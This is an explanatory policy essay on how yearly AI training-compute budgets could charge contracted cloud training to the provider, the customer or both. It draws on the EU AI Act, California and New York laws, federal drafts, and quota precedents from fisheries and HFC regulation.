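# Who is charged for contracted AI training under a compute budget: the cloud provider, the customer or both

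## Training budgets and the parties to a training contract

A training budget limits the computing power that an organisation may use to train AI models over a period, such as a year. Governments have so far regulated AI training one model at a time, whereas a budget would add up everything the organisation trains. Much AI training involves two parties, a developer (the customer) that rents computing power and a company, usually a cloud company (the provider), that supplies it. If each has a yearly limit, someone must decide whose limit the training counts against.

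A charging rule decides whether contracted training counts against the compute budget of the cloud provider, the customer or both. The choice affects how much training the law allows in total and how easily companies can get round it. Almost nobody has written about charging rules for AI training specifically, so much of the reasoning has to start from related rules and from arithmetic.

### Counting training compute

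Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation. For a budget, training compute means the total number of operations used to train a model, including later stages such as fine-tuning a finished model on a narrower task.

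There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One is to approximate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses this formula. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

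The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the fraction of that speed they reached. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. The developer knows the inputs to the first estimate, while the company that runs the machines knows most of the inputs to the second, and the two estimates may differ.

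Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, including large searches for good training settings. It also has a rule for converting between number formats, so that nobody can lower the compute count by switching to a coarser one. A yearly budget would need similar clauses and a decision about failed runs and experiments, which a per-model count can leave out but a budget on all of an organisation's training would presumably include.

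Regulators could in principle limit something other than FLOP, such as what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group behind the draft treaty, prefers FLOP because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it by monitoring chips, and it tracks a model's abilities reasonably well (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*).

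### A limit per run and a limit per year

A per-run threshold is a limit or trigger that applies to a single training run or model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. (In the Act, "provider" means the model's developer, but here it means the cloud company.) California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as did a US executive order that lapsed in January 2025.

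An entity-wide budget limits the sum instead. Write c(r) for the compute of run r:

- Per-run threshold: c(r) ≤ T, for every run r.
- Entity-wide budget: the sum of c(r), over all runs charged to organisation i in the year, ≤ B.

The main argument for counting the sum of a developer's training compute is that a large effort can be divided into smaller runs. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer trains nine models at 0.9 × 10^26 each, applying what it learns from each one to the next. The developer has used 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no single model has reached the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, raise the same concern about limits on single chips or devices, which a developer could evade by splitting one large run into many that each stay under the cap.

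The word "cumulative" in the EU Act prevents a developer from splitting one model's training into stages and counting each stage separately. It is less clear how the word applies to compute used on other models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists several techniques that complicate a per-model count, including knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Under a yearly budget, no one has to decide which model the operations belong to, because an organisation that trained both models within the year is charged for both.

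A compute budget works only if the operations can be observed, so it does not help with undeclared machines. Rahman found that a well-funded developer could spread a large run over many clusters, each too small to need registration. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that such training would call for further monitoring or restrictions.

A second argument for limiting the total is that research itself uses compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how many operations the original researchers had needed for each of 36 technical improvements used in two leading open models. The results weaken the argument, because even a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Barnett adds that the requirements are growing, so a cap near 10^24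 FLOP might start to slow research by 2028.

A per-run threshold has no counterpart to the phrase "charged to organisation i". Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state promises not to conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP and not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to conduct one. If a customer trains above that threshold on a provider's machines, the run is illegal whichever of them it is attributed to. Attribution still matters for deciding who files reports and pays penalties. Under a budget, it can also determine whether the run is legal, because the same 8 × 10^26 FLOP may be lawful on one company's account and unlawful on another's.

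### Where training budgets stand

As of December 2026, no law in force limits how much training compute an organisation may use in a year, and no known bill or treaty draft would itself set such a limit.

Existing statutes don't set compute budgets. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some legislative drafts single out companies instead of models, as does a Carnegie Endowment proposal for entity-based regulation. A discussion draft in the US House would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That threshold determines which developers have duties under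 the draft, but it doesn't limit their compute.

The treaty drafts are stricter, but they also apply per run or per cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four give numbers: Scher and colleagues' draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

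| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

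None of these figures is an annual amount per organisation. The strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, shows the gap most clearly. It would let anyone carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. A thousand runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP add up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the level at which a single run becomes illegal. Inspectors might well notice, because most of the chips involved would sit in monitored data centres and the draft also restricts research. But its article on training contains no running total for them to check.

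The clearest published description of a budget is a short passage in Barnett's 2025 paper. The budget caps the operations that an "actor", such as a researcher or AI developer, can use in a period, and the allowance resets at regular intervals or after an audit. Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month and suggests enforcing the cap by allocating cloud computing centrally or building counters into the chips. Barnett does not discuss which company counts as having used the operations when one rents machines to another.

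One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would apply to each company as a whole. It would require the company to devote a minimum share of its compute, say 70%, to running models for outside users, and another minimum, say 25%, to safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for everything else. Because these are shares, a company that doubled its chips could double its training too. Auditors would still have to decide whether chips that a cloud company rents out count toward its own total or the renter's. Permits also appear in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario described by Rodriguez and Cox, but there nations trade compute under a common cap.

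The closest proposal in Congress to a compute budget is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had announced an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, to make companies specify and keep to bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is plainly such an input, so it seems the Center could ask for a yearly compute budget, and it would then need a charging rule. That would be a regulator's decision under a law that Congress has not passed, and most of the draft's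 measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Who takes part in a training contract

Contracted training is common among leading AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only the biggest technology companies and the firms in "compute partnerships" with them can afford the largest training runs. A compute budget that excluded rented machines would miss many of the developers it was meant to cover.

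"Provider" and "customer" are also a simplification, because up to six parties can be involved between the chip and the finished model. The breakdown below is inferred from how cloud rental ordinarily works, not taken from a published classification, and contracts vary.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Who may use the chips, and for how long | The number and type of chips, and who leases them |
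| Data centre operator | The building, power, cooling and physical access | How much electricity each tenant draws |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts and access to the machines, which it can cut off | Who holds the account, which chips they reserved, and for how many hours |
| Reseller | Who receives the capacity that it has rented | Its supplier and its own customers, who may be strangers to each other |
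| Customer | The training code, the data, and when a run starts and stops | What the run is for and how many operations it takes |
| Owner of the finished model | Release, sale and further training of the model | The model itself, and whatever the contract obliges the customer to report |

One company often fills several of these roles. A large cloud company may own the chips and the building and train its own models there. In other cases, different companies fill them. Scher and colleagues point out that chip owners already use their chips remotely in other people's data centres. The customer and the model's owner can also differ, for instance when a bank pays a specialist firm to train a model that the bank will own.

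No single party automatically sees all the information a charging rule would need. Chip ownership is the easiest part to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to tell who trained on it, and only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks on compute providers' customers.

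Training compute also depends on what the customer uses the chips for. Suppose a provider rents 10,000 H100 chips to a customer for 30 days. At their top speed in a standard 16-bit format, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. If the customer trains a model at 40% of top speed, it uses about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it spends the month answering users' questions with an existing model, the training compute is zero. The provider might charge the same amount in all three cases. Power readings and network traffic may help the provider tell training from other work, but the customer already knows what it used the chips for.

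### A running example

A single invented case makes it possible to compare charging rules on equal terms. Its numbers describe no real company.

Every organisation may use up to 10 × 10^26 FLOP for training in a year. Provider P, a cloud company that also develops AI, uses 7 × 10^26 to train its own models. Customer C, a developer, uses 4 × 10^26 on its own chips and another 8 × 10^26 on machines rented from P.

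| Training in the year | Amount (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| P's own models, on P's machines | 7 |
| C's models, on C's machines | 4 |
| C's models, on machines rented from P | 8 |
| Real use, total | 19 |

These amounts are large but not absurd. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so one organisation's budget would cover about fifteen runs of that size. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, using the whole budget would take about 32,000 H100 chips running all year.

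The case leaves out most of the complications of real contracts. P and C own no part of each other, C rents directly from P and owns the models it trains, and everyone agrees on the count. The 7 clearly belongs to P and the 4 to C, so a charging rule only has to determine who is charged for the 8.

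## How laws and proposals decide who trained a model

Laws on advanced AI already have to identify the company responsible for a model, and a charging rule could borrow their definitions. Suppose that all 8 × 10^26 FLOP of contracted work in the running example goes into one model for customer C. The contract could be a plain rental, in which C's engineers run their own code on provider P's machines, or commissioned training, in which P's engineers train the model to C's order and hand it over. The machines perform the same operations either way. Apart from one EU example that comes close, the legal texts don't discuss this case directly, so the results for P and C are inferences from the wording.

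### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model (here called the "AI Act provider", to distinguish it from a cloud provider such as P). Article 3(3) defines the AI Act provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example that nearly matches commissioned training. If one company develops a model on another's behalf and the second company puts it on the market, the second is the AI Act provider. So C is the AI Act provider under both contracts if it releases the model. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository also remains the AI Act provider. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret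 the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The example depends on the words "on its behalf", which the guidelines don't define. Suppose instead P trains the model first and C then buys an exclusive licence to it. If this happens on the EU market, P is the provider under the AI Act, because it developed a model and made it available to another company. The two deals could differ in little more than whether C signed before or after training began. A budget that followed the Act would let the companies choose who is charged by choosing when to sign.

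Unreleased models are a bigger problem. If C keeps the model for its own research, the model may have no provider under the AI Act. The Commission narrows this gap by treating some internal use as placing the model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company sells. But some models would still have no provider, and a compute budget has to charge someone for training them too.

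The Act can also treat a company that had no part in the training as the model's provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market from its licence, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission regards the second company as the provider under the Act. This makes sense for safety duties, since someone within reach of EU law has to answer for the model. It would be an odd rule for charging compute, because a software firm could be charged 8 × 10^26 FLOP for training it never ordered.

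### Models that another company modifies

Customers often start from a finished model and train it further. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a company that does this independently becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change that large to alter the model's risks in ways the original developer couldn't foresee, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that size.

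Suppose P trained a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and C trains it further with 1.9 × 10^26. C does not become the model's provider under the AI Act, because it falls just short of the threshold of a third of the original compute, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But C has used almost a fifth of a yearly budget. The extra training doesn't clearly belong to P either, because the Commission counts later development as part of P's model when P does it or someone else does it for P. A yearly total based on these rules could leave out C's training.

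The answer can also depend on what C knows. If C can't be expected to know P's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. C's 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP is far above it, so C would become the AI Act provider after all. P could therefore change C's legal position by keeping P's training compute secret.

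According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission would decide case by case who modified a model, and control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface. The customer then typically supplies the data and settings, while the cloud company holds the weights and runs the job. This is the clearest hint in the guidelines that the company running the training might count as having done it, even when a customer asked for the work.

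### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", so the test doesn't depend on release. The same person must also have used, or intend to use, computing power above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

In a plain rental, SB 53's definition of a frontier developer points to C, which started the run and used the machines. P only supplied them, which probably does not count as training the model. Commissioned training is harder to classify, because P's engineers trained the model, while C arguably initiated the training by ordering it. Each company could also claim that the other "used" the computing power, since P operated the chips and C paid for them. SB 53 does not define "trained," "initiated" or "used," and its definition does not limit a model to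 one frontier developer, so a court could reasonably name C, P or both.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer may not matter for a company like P, which probably meets it already by training its own models with 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, whatever it does for C. But P still needs to know whether C's model counts as one of P's models, because a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing the catastrophic risks of its frontier models. SB 53 has no separate rule for deciding which models those are.

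SB 53 is somewhat clearer about fine-tuning. It counts a model's compute as the original training run plus any later modifications the developer makes. If P trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and C adds 0.1 × 10^26, the modified model is above the threshold. C probably isn't a frontier developer, because it used only about a twentieth of the total itself, but someone could read the counting clause as adding P's original run to C's figure.

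SB 53 places its larger duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. But it has no similar clause for adding up their compute.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These would also be sensible tests for a charging rule. Plain rental does fairly well on them because P's records can confirm who held the account. Commissioned training does worse because the answer may depend on who initiated what.

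New York's amended RAISE Act defines a frontier developer the same way California's law does. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm adds that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. That might allow the department to decide what "trained" means when one company trains a model for another under contract.

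The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) also allow a "person" to be a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". If P and C worked closely enough on a model, New York might treat them as a single frontier developer. This is useful for safety duties, because two companies can't escape them by each doing half the work. Under a compute budget, the regulator might add the group's training to its members' accounts, or it might treat the group as a new organisation with its own budget of 10 × 10^26 FLOP. The second reading would let companies create new budgets by forming partnerships.

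New York also tracks who owns a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to file a statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owners. Tracking ownership works for a register, but if a compute budget charged a model's current owner, C could train a model, sell it later and pass the charge to the buyer.

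Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. Revenue is easier to look up, but it is a poor measure of how much a company trains, especially a young company spending its investors' money.

### Federal proposals and Executive Order 14110

Three proposals are before Congress, and none has become law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, announced the original version in July and described it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that a developer's duties under that version would depend on its size. Representative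 Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised bill.

Unlike the state laws, the draft of the wider framework would count a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A new company with rich investors and no sales could rent 8 × 10^26 FLOP from P and stay outside the definition. If a compute budget used the same revenue threshold, P's customers would have a reason to train their models through such companies.

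Identifying the right company would matter more under the other two proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. That duty would presumably fall on C under either contract, since C wants to release the model. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, including for internal use, so it would reach some models that the EU's market-based test misses. But when C commissions the training, P has the model first, and evaluators stationed at C might see it only after P had finished training it.

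The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. P and C would then each want the other to be the developer. Hashim and colleagues describe the duties under the three proposals but not how any proposal would divide a training contract between two companies.

An earlier federal measure avoided the choice by giving each side its own task. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report when they were developing the most powerful models, including their training activities, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. Separately, it directed the department to propose rules for cloud providers, which would have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large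 model with potential for malicious cyber activity. (US export rules on remote access to chips also place duties on the supplier.)

If C were a foreign company, both C and P might have had to report something about the same 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That would have been fine, since the government could compare the two reports. But subtracting the same training from two budgets would use up 16 × 10^26 FLOP of permitted training when only 8 × 10^26 was done.

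### A test based on yearly spending

The proposal closest to a yearly total uses money as its measure. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as organisations instead of individual models. One reason they give is that the boundaries between models are hard to draw. Developers constantly combine, fine-tune and update models, so a law that applies to each new model has to define when a changed model counts as new. Another reason is that some risks, such as the theft of a developer's algorithms, have little to do with any one model.

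Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research and development aimed at models with broad, human-like intellectual abilities. They offer it as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

The sample wording doesn't mention contracted work. C's payments to P would clearly count as C's spending, but it's less clear whether P's own costs would count as P's. The covered research includes "any activity intended to develop or train" such models, and the model need not belong to the company that spends the money. Suppose C pays P $900 million for commissioned training, and P spends $600 million of that on staff, power and machines. C has spent $900 million on covered research and P has arguably spent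 $600 million, so one contract adds $1.5 billion to the two companies' combined totals. If P also spent $500 million on its own models, the contract would put P over the threshold.

The sample wording also has no clause on related companies. In their discussion, Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several firms to keep each one below $1 billion. They answer that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, labour law can treat several firms as one enterprise, and banking regulators look for common control. They also expect evasion to be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

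That answer is fairly convincing for a law that covers perhaps five or ten companies and depends only on whether each is large. It would be weaker for a compute budget, which gives even a company known to be large a reason to divide itself, since each new firm might bring another 10 × 10^26 FLOP. Veil piercing is also slow. By the time a court decided that two firms were really one, they could have finished training and entered a new budget year.

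Money is also an imperfect measure of operations, because two customers may pay different prices for the same chips and a dollar buys more computing each year. A FLOP budget would avoid this, but it would bring back some of the difficulties that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to prefer spending. They ask, for example, whether training compute should include generating synthetic data, or the work repeated when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. There is also the question of models that keep learning while people use them. If all of that use counted as training, P's ordinary business of running models for customers could start to use up someone's training budget.

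### From a responsible company to a yearly total

In a plain rental, nearly every definition leads to C. They diverge when P's staff do the training.

| Definition | What it depends on | Plain rental | Commissioned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developing or commissioning a model and marketing it | C, if it releases the model | C, if it releases the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training a model or initiating its training | C | C, P or both |
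| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developing a model, or supplying certain foreign customers | C; also P if C is foreign | C, and probably P |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Spending over $1 billion a year | C, if it spends enough; possibly P | C, P or both, if they spend enough |

Even if it were clear who trained each model, that wouldn't produce a yearly total. The definitions are meant to identify who must write a safety plan or file a report, and for that purpose, naming two companies or overlooking a small one does little harm. A compute budget, however, has to charge every operation to an account exactly once, in the right year.

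One obstacle to using legal compute figures in a budget is that they can count the same training more than once. Under the European Commission's method, a model's cumulative compute includes the compute behind any existing weights that the developer built into it. Suppose P trains a base model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and three customers each train it further with 2.5 × 10^26. Each customer's model then has a cumulative figure of 8.5 × 10^26. The figures for the four models add up to 31.5 × 10^26, although the machines performed only 13.5 × 10^26, because the sum counts the base model's training four times. Including that training in each figure is right for judging how capable a model might be, but a budget should charge each customer for only 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

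The Commission lets developers leave other work out of the count: exploratory research that leads to better training methods, the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one, and the training of auxiliary models that score a model's answers during training. Suppose C spends all 4 × 10^26 FLOP from its own chips on exploratory research. C would report 8 × 10^26 for the year and appear to be within its budget, although it had used 12 × 10^26. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create a similar gap, because a developer whose models all stay below the laws' threshold is not a frontier developer, however much training compute it uses in total.

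Under the California and New York definitions, a company that has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer no matter when it did so. Under the AI Act, a company might not become a provider until it releases the model, perhaps a year after training. But if C's run on P's machines lasted from November to February, a yearly budget would have to divide the 8 × 10^26 FLOP between two years, and only a dated record of machine use could show how much belonged to each.

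The permitted error is also large for a budget, though it is reasonable for a threshold that most models fall far below. The Commission accepts an estimate of a model's training compute if the developer honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%. A company that reported 8 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 10.4 × 10^26, more than the whole yearly budget, and still have followed the guidelines.

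## Charging the customer who orders the training

The simplest charging rule subtracts contracted training from the budget of the customer that ordered it. In the running example, the 8 × 10^26 FLOP that customer C trained on provider P's machines would count against C's budget, along with the 4 × 10^26 that C trained on its own. P stays at 7 × 10^26. C reaches 12 × 10^26, which is 2 × 10^26 over the limit, so it would have to rent less from P or train less on its own chips. P has 3 × 10^26 to spare, but C can't use it unless the law lets companies trade.

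The main reason to charge C is that C decides whether the training happens. It chooses the model, the data and the size of the run, and it normally keeps the result. If C lost interest, P would probably rent the same machines to someone else. The rule also treats rented and owned chips alike. C would still be charged 12 × 10^26 if it had bought every chip itself, so it can't reduce its charge by moving work to a cloud company. The charges add up to 19 × 10^26, which equals the amount of training that took place.

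Britain's tax authority, HMRC, uses similar reasoning to decide who receives a subsidy. When one company contracts research to another, HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) tax reliefs* (2024) normally gives the relief to the company that decided to do the research, because this best encourages such decisions. A charge on that company should likewise discourage them.

C also controls the training code, so it is the company best placed to save operations. Barnett points out that researchers under a cap could try to get more out of the operations they are allowed, which would weaken the cap, but expects even a doubling of the effective cap to make relatively little difference.

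The rule's practical weakness is that the regulator must find out how much C trained on other companies' machines. P can help measure the part done on its own machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a provider estimates how much computing a customer has used on a cluster. Even if P doesn't know what C was doing, the estimate sets an upper limit on C's training there, because C can't have trained with more operations than it used in total. But if C rents from four providers, none of them can see whether C has passed its yearly limit.

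### Purchases and partnerships

The closest published treatment of the question, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), also counts contracted work towards the customer's total. It proposes seven principles for counting the money and computing behind an AI system so that developers can't evade legal thresholds. One is to count what a developer incurs through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships". C's rental from P is a purchase, so it would count towards the total for C's model. Commissioned training would count too, because the paper includes outsourced parts of development.

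Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, much as New York's definitions might.

Casper and colleagues exempt resources that are openly available and free. If C downloads an open model that P trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, that compute does not count toward C's total. One reason is that development records for open models and datasets are often inconsistent. The other is that anyone can already use these resources. But C could abuse the exemption by training most of a model, publishing it, and then starting the count from the published version. So they suggest that regulators might still count anything a developer itself released shortly before it began a new model, for example within six months.

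A yearly budget wouldn't need that exception, because the first stage would count against C's budget when C trained it, and publishing the model wouldn't restore that compute. The exemption would matter more if another company, D, trained the first stage and published it for C to continue. C and D are one developer under the paper's definition if they have a formal agreement, but if they have only an informal understanding, they are two, and C can build on D's training without it counting against C's budget.

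A regulator running a yearly budget would have to decide how many limits a partnership has, as with New York's groups. If P and C became partners and shared one limit of 10 × 10^26 for all their training, they would exceed it by 9 × 10^26. If they pooled two limits, they would have 20 × 10^26, which would cover C's excess.

Buying the outputs of a trained model raises a different problem. Casper and colleagues want a model's total to include the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs helped to train it. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the computing used to train its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Suppose P trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells its outputs to C. Those FLOP belong in the total for C's model, but P has already been charged for them. A rule that charges the customer therefore has to separate training that C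 orders from training that went into something C buys ready-made.

Casper and colleagues wrote without a specific law in mind and didn't set out to answer these questions. Their count covers everything that led to a finished system, in any year. The itemised, auditable report they propose would still suit a yearly budget, since each entry could name the company that ordered the work and the company that ran it.

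### Chartered fishing vessels

International fisheries already use a customer rule. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages tuna fishing in the Atlantic, where countries hold catch quotas. When a company in one country charters a vessel registered in another, ICCAT's (2013) recommendation on chartering counts the catch against the quota of the chartering country, not the quota of the country where the vessel is registered.

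The recommendation excludes bareboat charters, in which the charterer hires a vessel without its crew. The vessels it covers normally come with a crew, so chartering one is more like commissioning training, where P's engineers do the work, than like plain rental. This makes the precedent more useful, because the case for charging C is less obvious when training is commissioned.

When two countries agree a charter, the chartering country gives ICCAT details of the vessel, its owner, the quota and the length of the charter, and the vessel's home country separately confirms its consent. Both report again when the charter ends. A similar rule for compute would require P and C to register a training contract before the run starts. Otherwise P could wait until the end of the year, see that it had exceeded its budget, and relabel some of its own training as C's.

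The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has a similar rule, which its *Chartering agreement comparison document* (2026) compares with a proposed replacement. The existing rule counts the whole catch against the charterer's quota, including fish thrown back. By analogy, the compute used for failed runs and abandoned experiments would count against C's budget, along with the compute used for the finished model.

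The rule has been hard to apply on the day a vessel switches from one country's quota to the other's, because members were unsure whose quota applied. The proposed changes would apply a single set of rules to each full calendar day. They would also make the vessel unload any fish caught under its home country's authorisation before it starts fishing for the charterer. A cluster that P uses in March and C uses in April would need a similar handover, with a count of the operations performed up to that point. A cluster can also run jobs for P and C at the same time, so the records would have to show which chips each was using.

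The two tuna commissions' texts show that governments can agree on a customer rule, but not how well it protects the fish. Under a compute budget, a customer could also form a new company to get another budget. A fishing company can't get another quota this way, because fishing quotas belong to countries.

### New companies with new budgets

An AI developer can easily set up a new company. Suppose C sets up company D and moves 4 × 10^26 FLOP of its training there. C is now at 8 × 10^26, D is at 4 × 10^26 and P is still at 7 × 10^26. All three are within their limits, although the machines perform the same total of 19 × 10^26 FLOP as before.

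The obvious remedy is a clause that gives affiliated companies one shared budget, but it depends on knowing who owns D. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that developers could use shell companies to hide their ultimate owners, and proposes making providers responsible for detecting when one organisation poses as several customers. It adds that a government team could run its own spot checks, because few organisations currently seek very large amounts of computing. A yearly budget would make such checks harder, since C might divide its work among companies that each rent an unremarkable amount.

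Even perfect information about ownership wouldn't limit the total. D could be a truly independent company, founded by people who used to work at C and paid for by other investors. If there are n organisations and each may use B FLOP a year, then:

total training ≤ n × B

If each organisation has a yearly budget of B FLOP, an industry needs at least X/B organisations to carry out X FLOP of training lawfully in a year. With a budget of 10^27 FLOP each, ten organisations can use 10^28 FLOP in a year, and a hundred can use 10^29. The rule doesn't limit the number of organisations, so total compute has no ceiling. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop any one developer from getting too far ahead. If the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, the budget fails whenever enough new developers can get money and chips.

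A ceiling requires a fixed total that includes newcomers' budgets. The EU does this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases used mainly in cooling equipment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024), the European Commission gives individual producers and importers quotas within an overall limit, and reserves a smaller part of that limit for newcomers and for existing companies that want to expand.

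Suppose a regulator set a total of 20 × 10^26 FLOP for the running example, gave P and C 9 × 10^26 each and kept 2 × 10^26 for newcomers. C and its new company D could then use at most 11 × 10^26 between them, which is 1 × 10^26 less than C wants. Founding ten companies wouldn't raise that limit, because all ten would draw on the same reserve. But it would hurt real newcomers, who would have to share the reserve with C's companies.

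Something like this may have happened with HFCs. UNEP's *International special issue 2019-20* noted a "huge influx" of companies into the EU's HFC registry, with 1,699 reporting in 2017, a third more than the year before. Some were probably ordinary new businesses, but the EU has since tried to discourage artificial ones. It now charges for quotas, partly to keep the market from splitting further. According to Croatia's environment ministry, companies with the same beneficial owner count as one for quota purposes, and only one company can register at each physical address.

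The ownership rule would be easy to apply to compute. The address rule is less suitable because it requires a permanent business site with its own staff and equipment. That would exclude many shell companies, but it might also exclude a real AI start-up that rents all its machines.

### Customers outside the regime

Charging the customer works only if the customer has a budget. If C is based in a country without training budgets, P can train 8 × 10^26 FLOP for it without the compute counting against any budget. A developer that does have a budget could also avoid using it by asking a company in such a country to place the order.

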